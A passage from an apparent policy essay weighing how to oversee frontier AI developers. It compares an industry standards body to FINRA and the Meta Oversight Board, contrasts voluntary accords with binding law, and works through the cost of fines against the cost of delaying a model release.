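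Such a standards body would help a safety committee a great deal, because the committee could ask whether a model met a standard that its own chief executive had not written. It would also reduce a strict company's fear of losing customers to a lax one, as long as both follow the same standard.

The comparison with FINRA is too generous, though, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public as a broker. The three AI companies are setting up their group without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If they fund the group and choose its leaders, it may be independent of any one chief executive but not of the three companies together. A company could also leave if it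 disliked a result. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had more influence at the Peach Bottom plant after a regulator closed it.

Musk has suggested that developers, including some of the leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Rivals would be motivated to look hard for flaws, but also to exaggerate them. Developers would also be reluctant to show competitors their best work.

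Two days after the White House meeting, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Meta set up the board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board is a useful model because Meta pays for it through a trust, so the company can't cut a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. Meta has also agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts.

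But Meta only has to respond to the Oversight Board's advice on general policies, and may reject it. An AI safety body with the same powers could stop one release, but the chief executive could still rewrite the thresholds for the next, so the body would need authority over the rules as well as single cases. It would also have to work much faster, because a launch usually can't wait for weeks the way an appeal about a deleted post can.

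### Promises or duties?

Supporters of the accord see it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was something "the whole industry could come to", and the signatories accept that lawmakers might eventually turn it into law. The vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to remarks covered in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework in many ways a positive step but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

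Speed is probably the best argument for voluntary measures. The companies went from signing the accord to agreeing on dates in about nine weeks, while Congress remained deadlocked. Laws can also go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already made the conclusions of an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Voluntary promises also sometimes change what companies do. OpenAI created its safety committee before any government required it to, and Zico Kolter testified that the committee had delayed two models.

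Critics reply that the companies are promising to police themselves, and Basu (2026) sums up the terms the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. Promises to self-police are least reliable when executives are pressing for speed. *The New York Times* reported on the unheeded warnings at OpenAI on the day the companies signed. According to Duball's summary, the report drew on emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

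Some developers seem to agree that promises are not enough. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access". A developer that expects to accept such checks anyway has good reason to want a law that makes its competitors accept them too.

A binding duty still has to be expensive to break. In the earlier hypothetical example, delaying a model would cost the company $400 million, far more than a $1 million penalty in California. If the company had annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. Delaying would then cost less than the expected fine only if the chance of being caught and fined in full was above about 27%. Lawsuits could add to the cost of going ahead. OpenAI already faces a class action over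 the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products.

Fines and lawsuits would give the whole company a reason to be careful, but removing the chief executive from the safety committee would require a separate rule, which could be short. Lawmakers could adopt the accord's fourth commitment, use the definition of independence from the audit committee rules, and let the safety committee choose the auditor. They would not have to specify how to test a model, which is what is most likely to change before a law takes effect.
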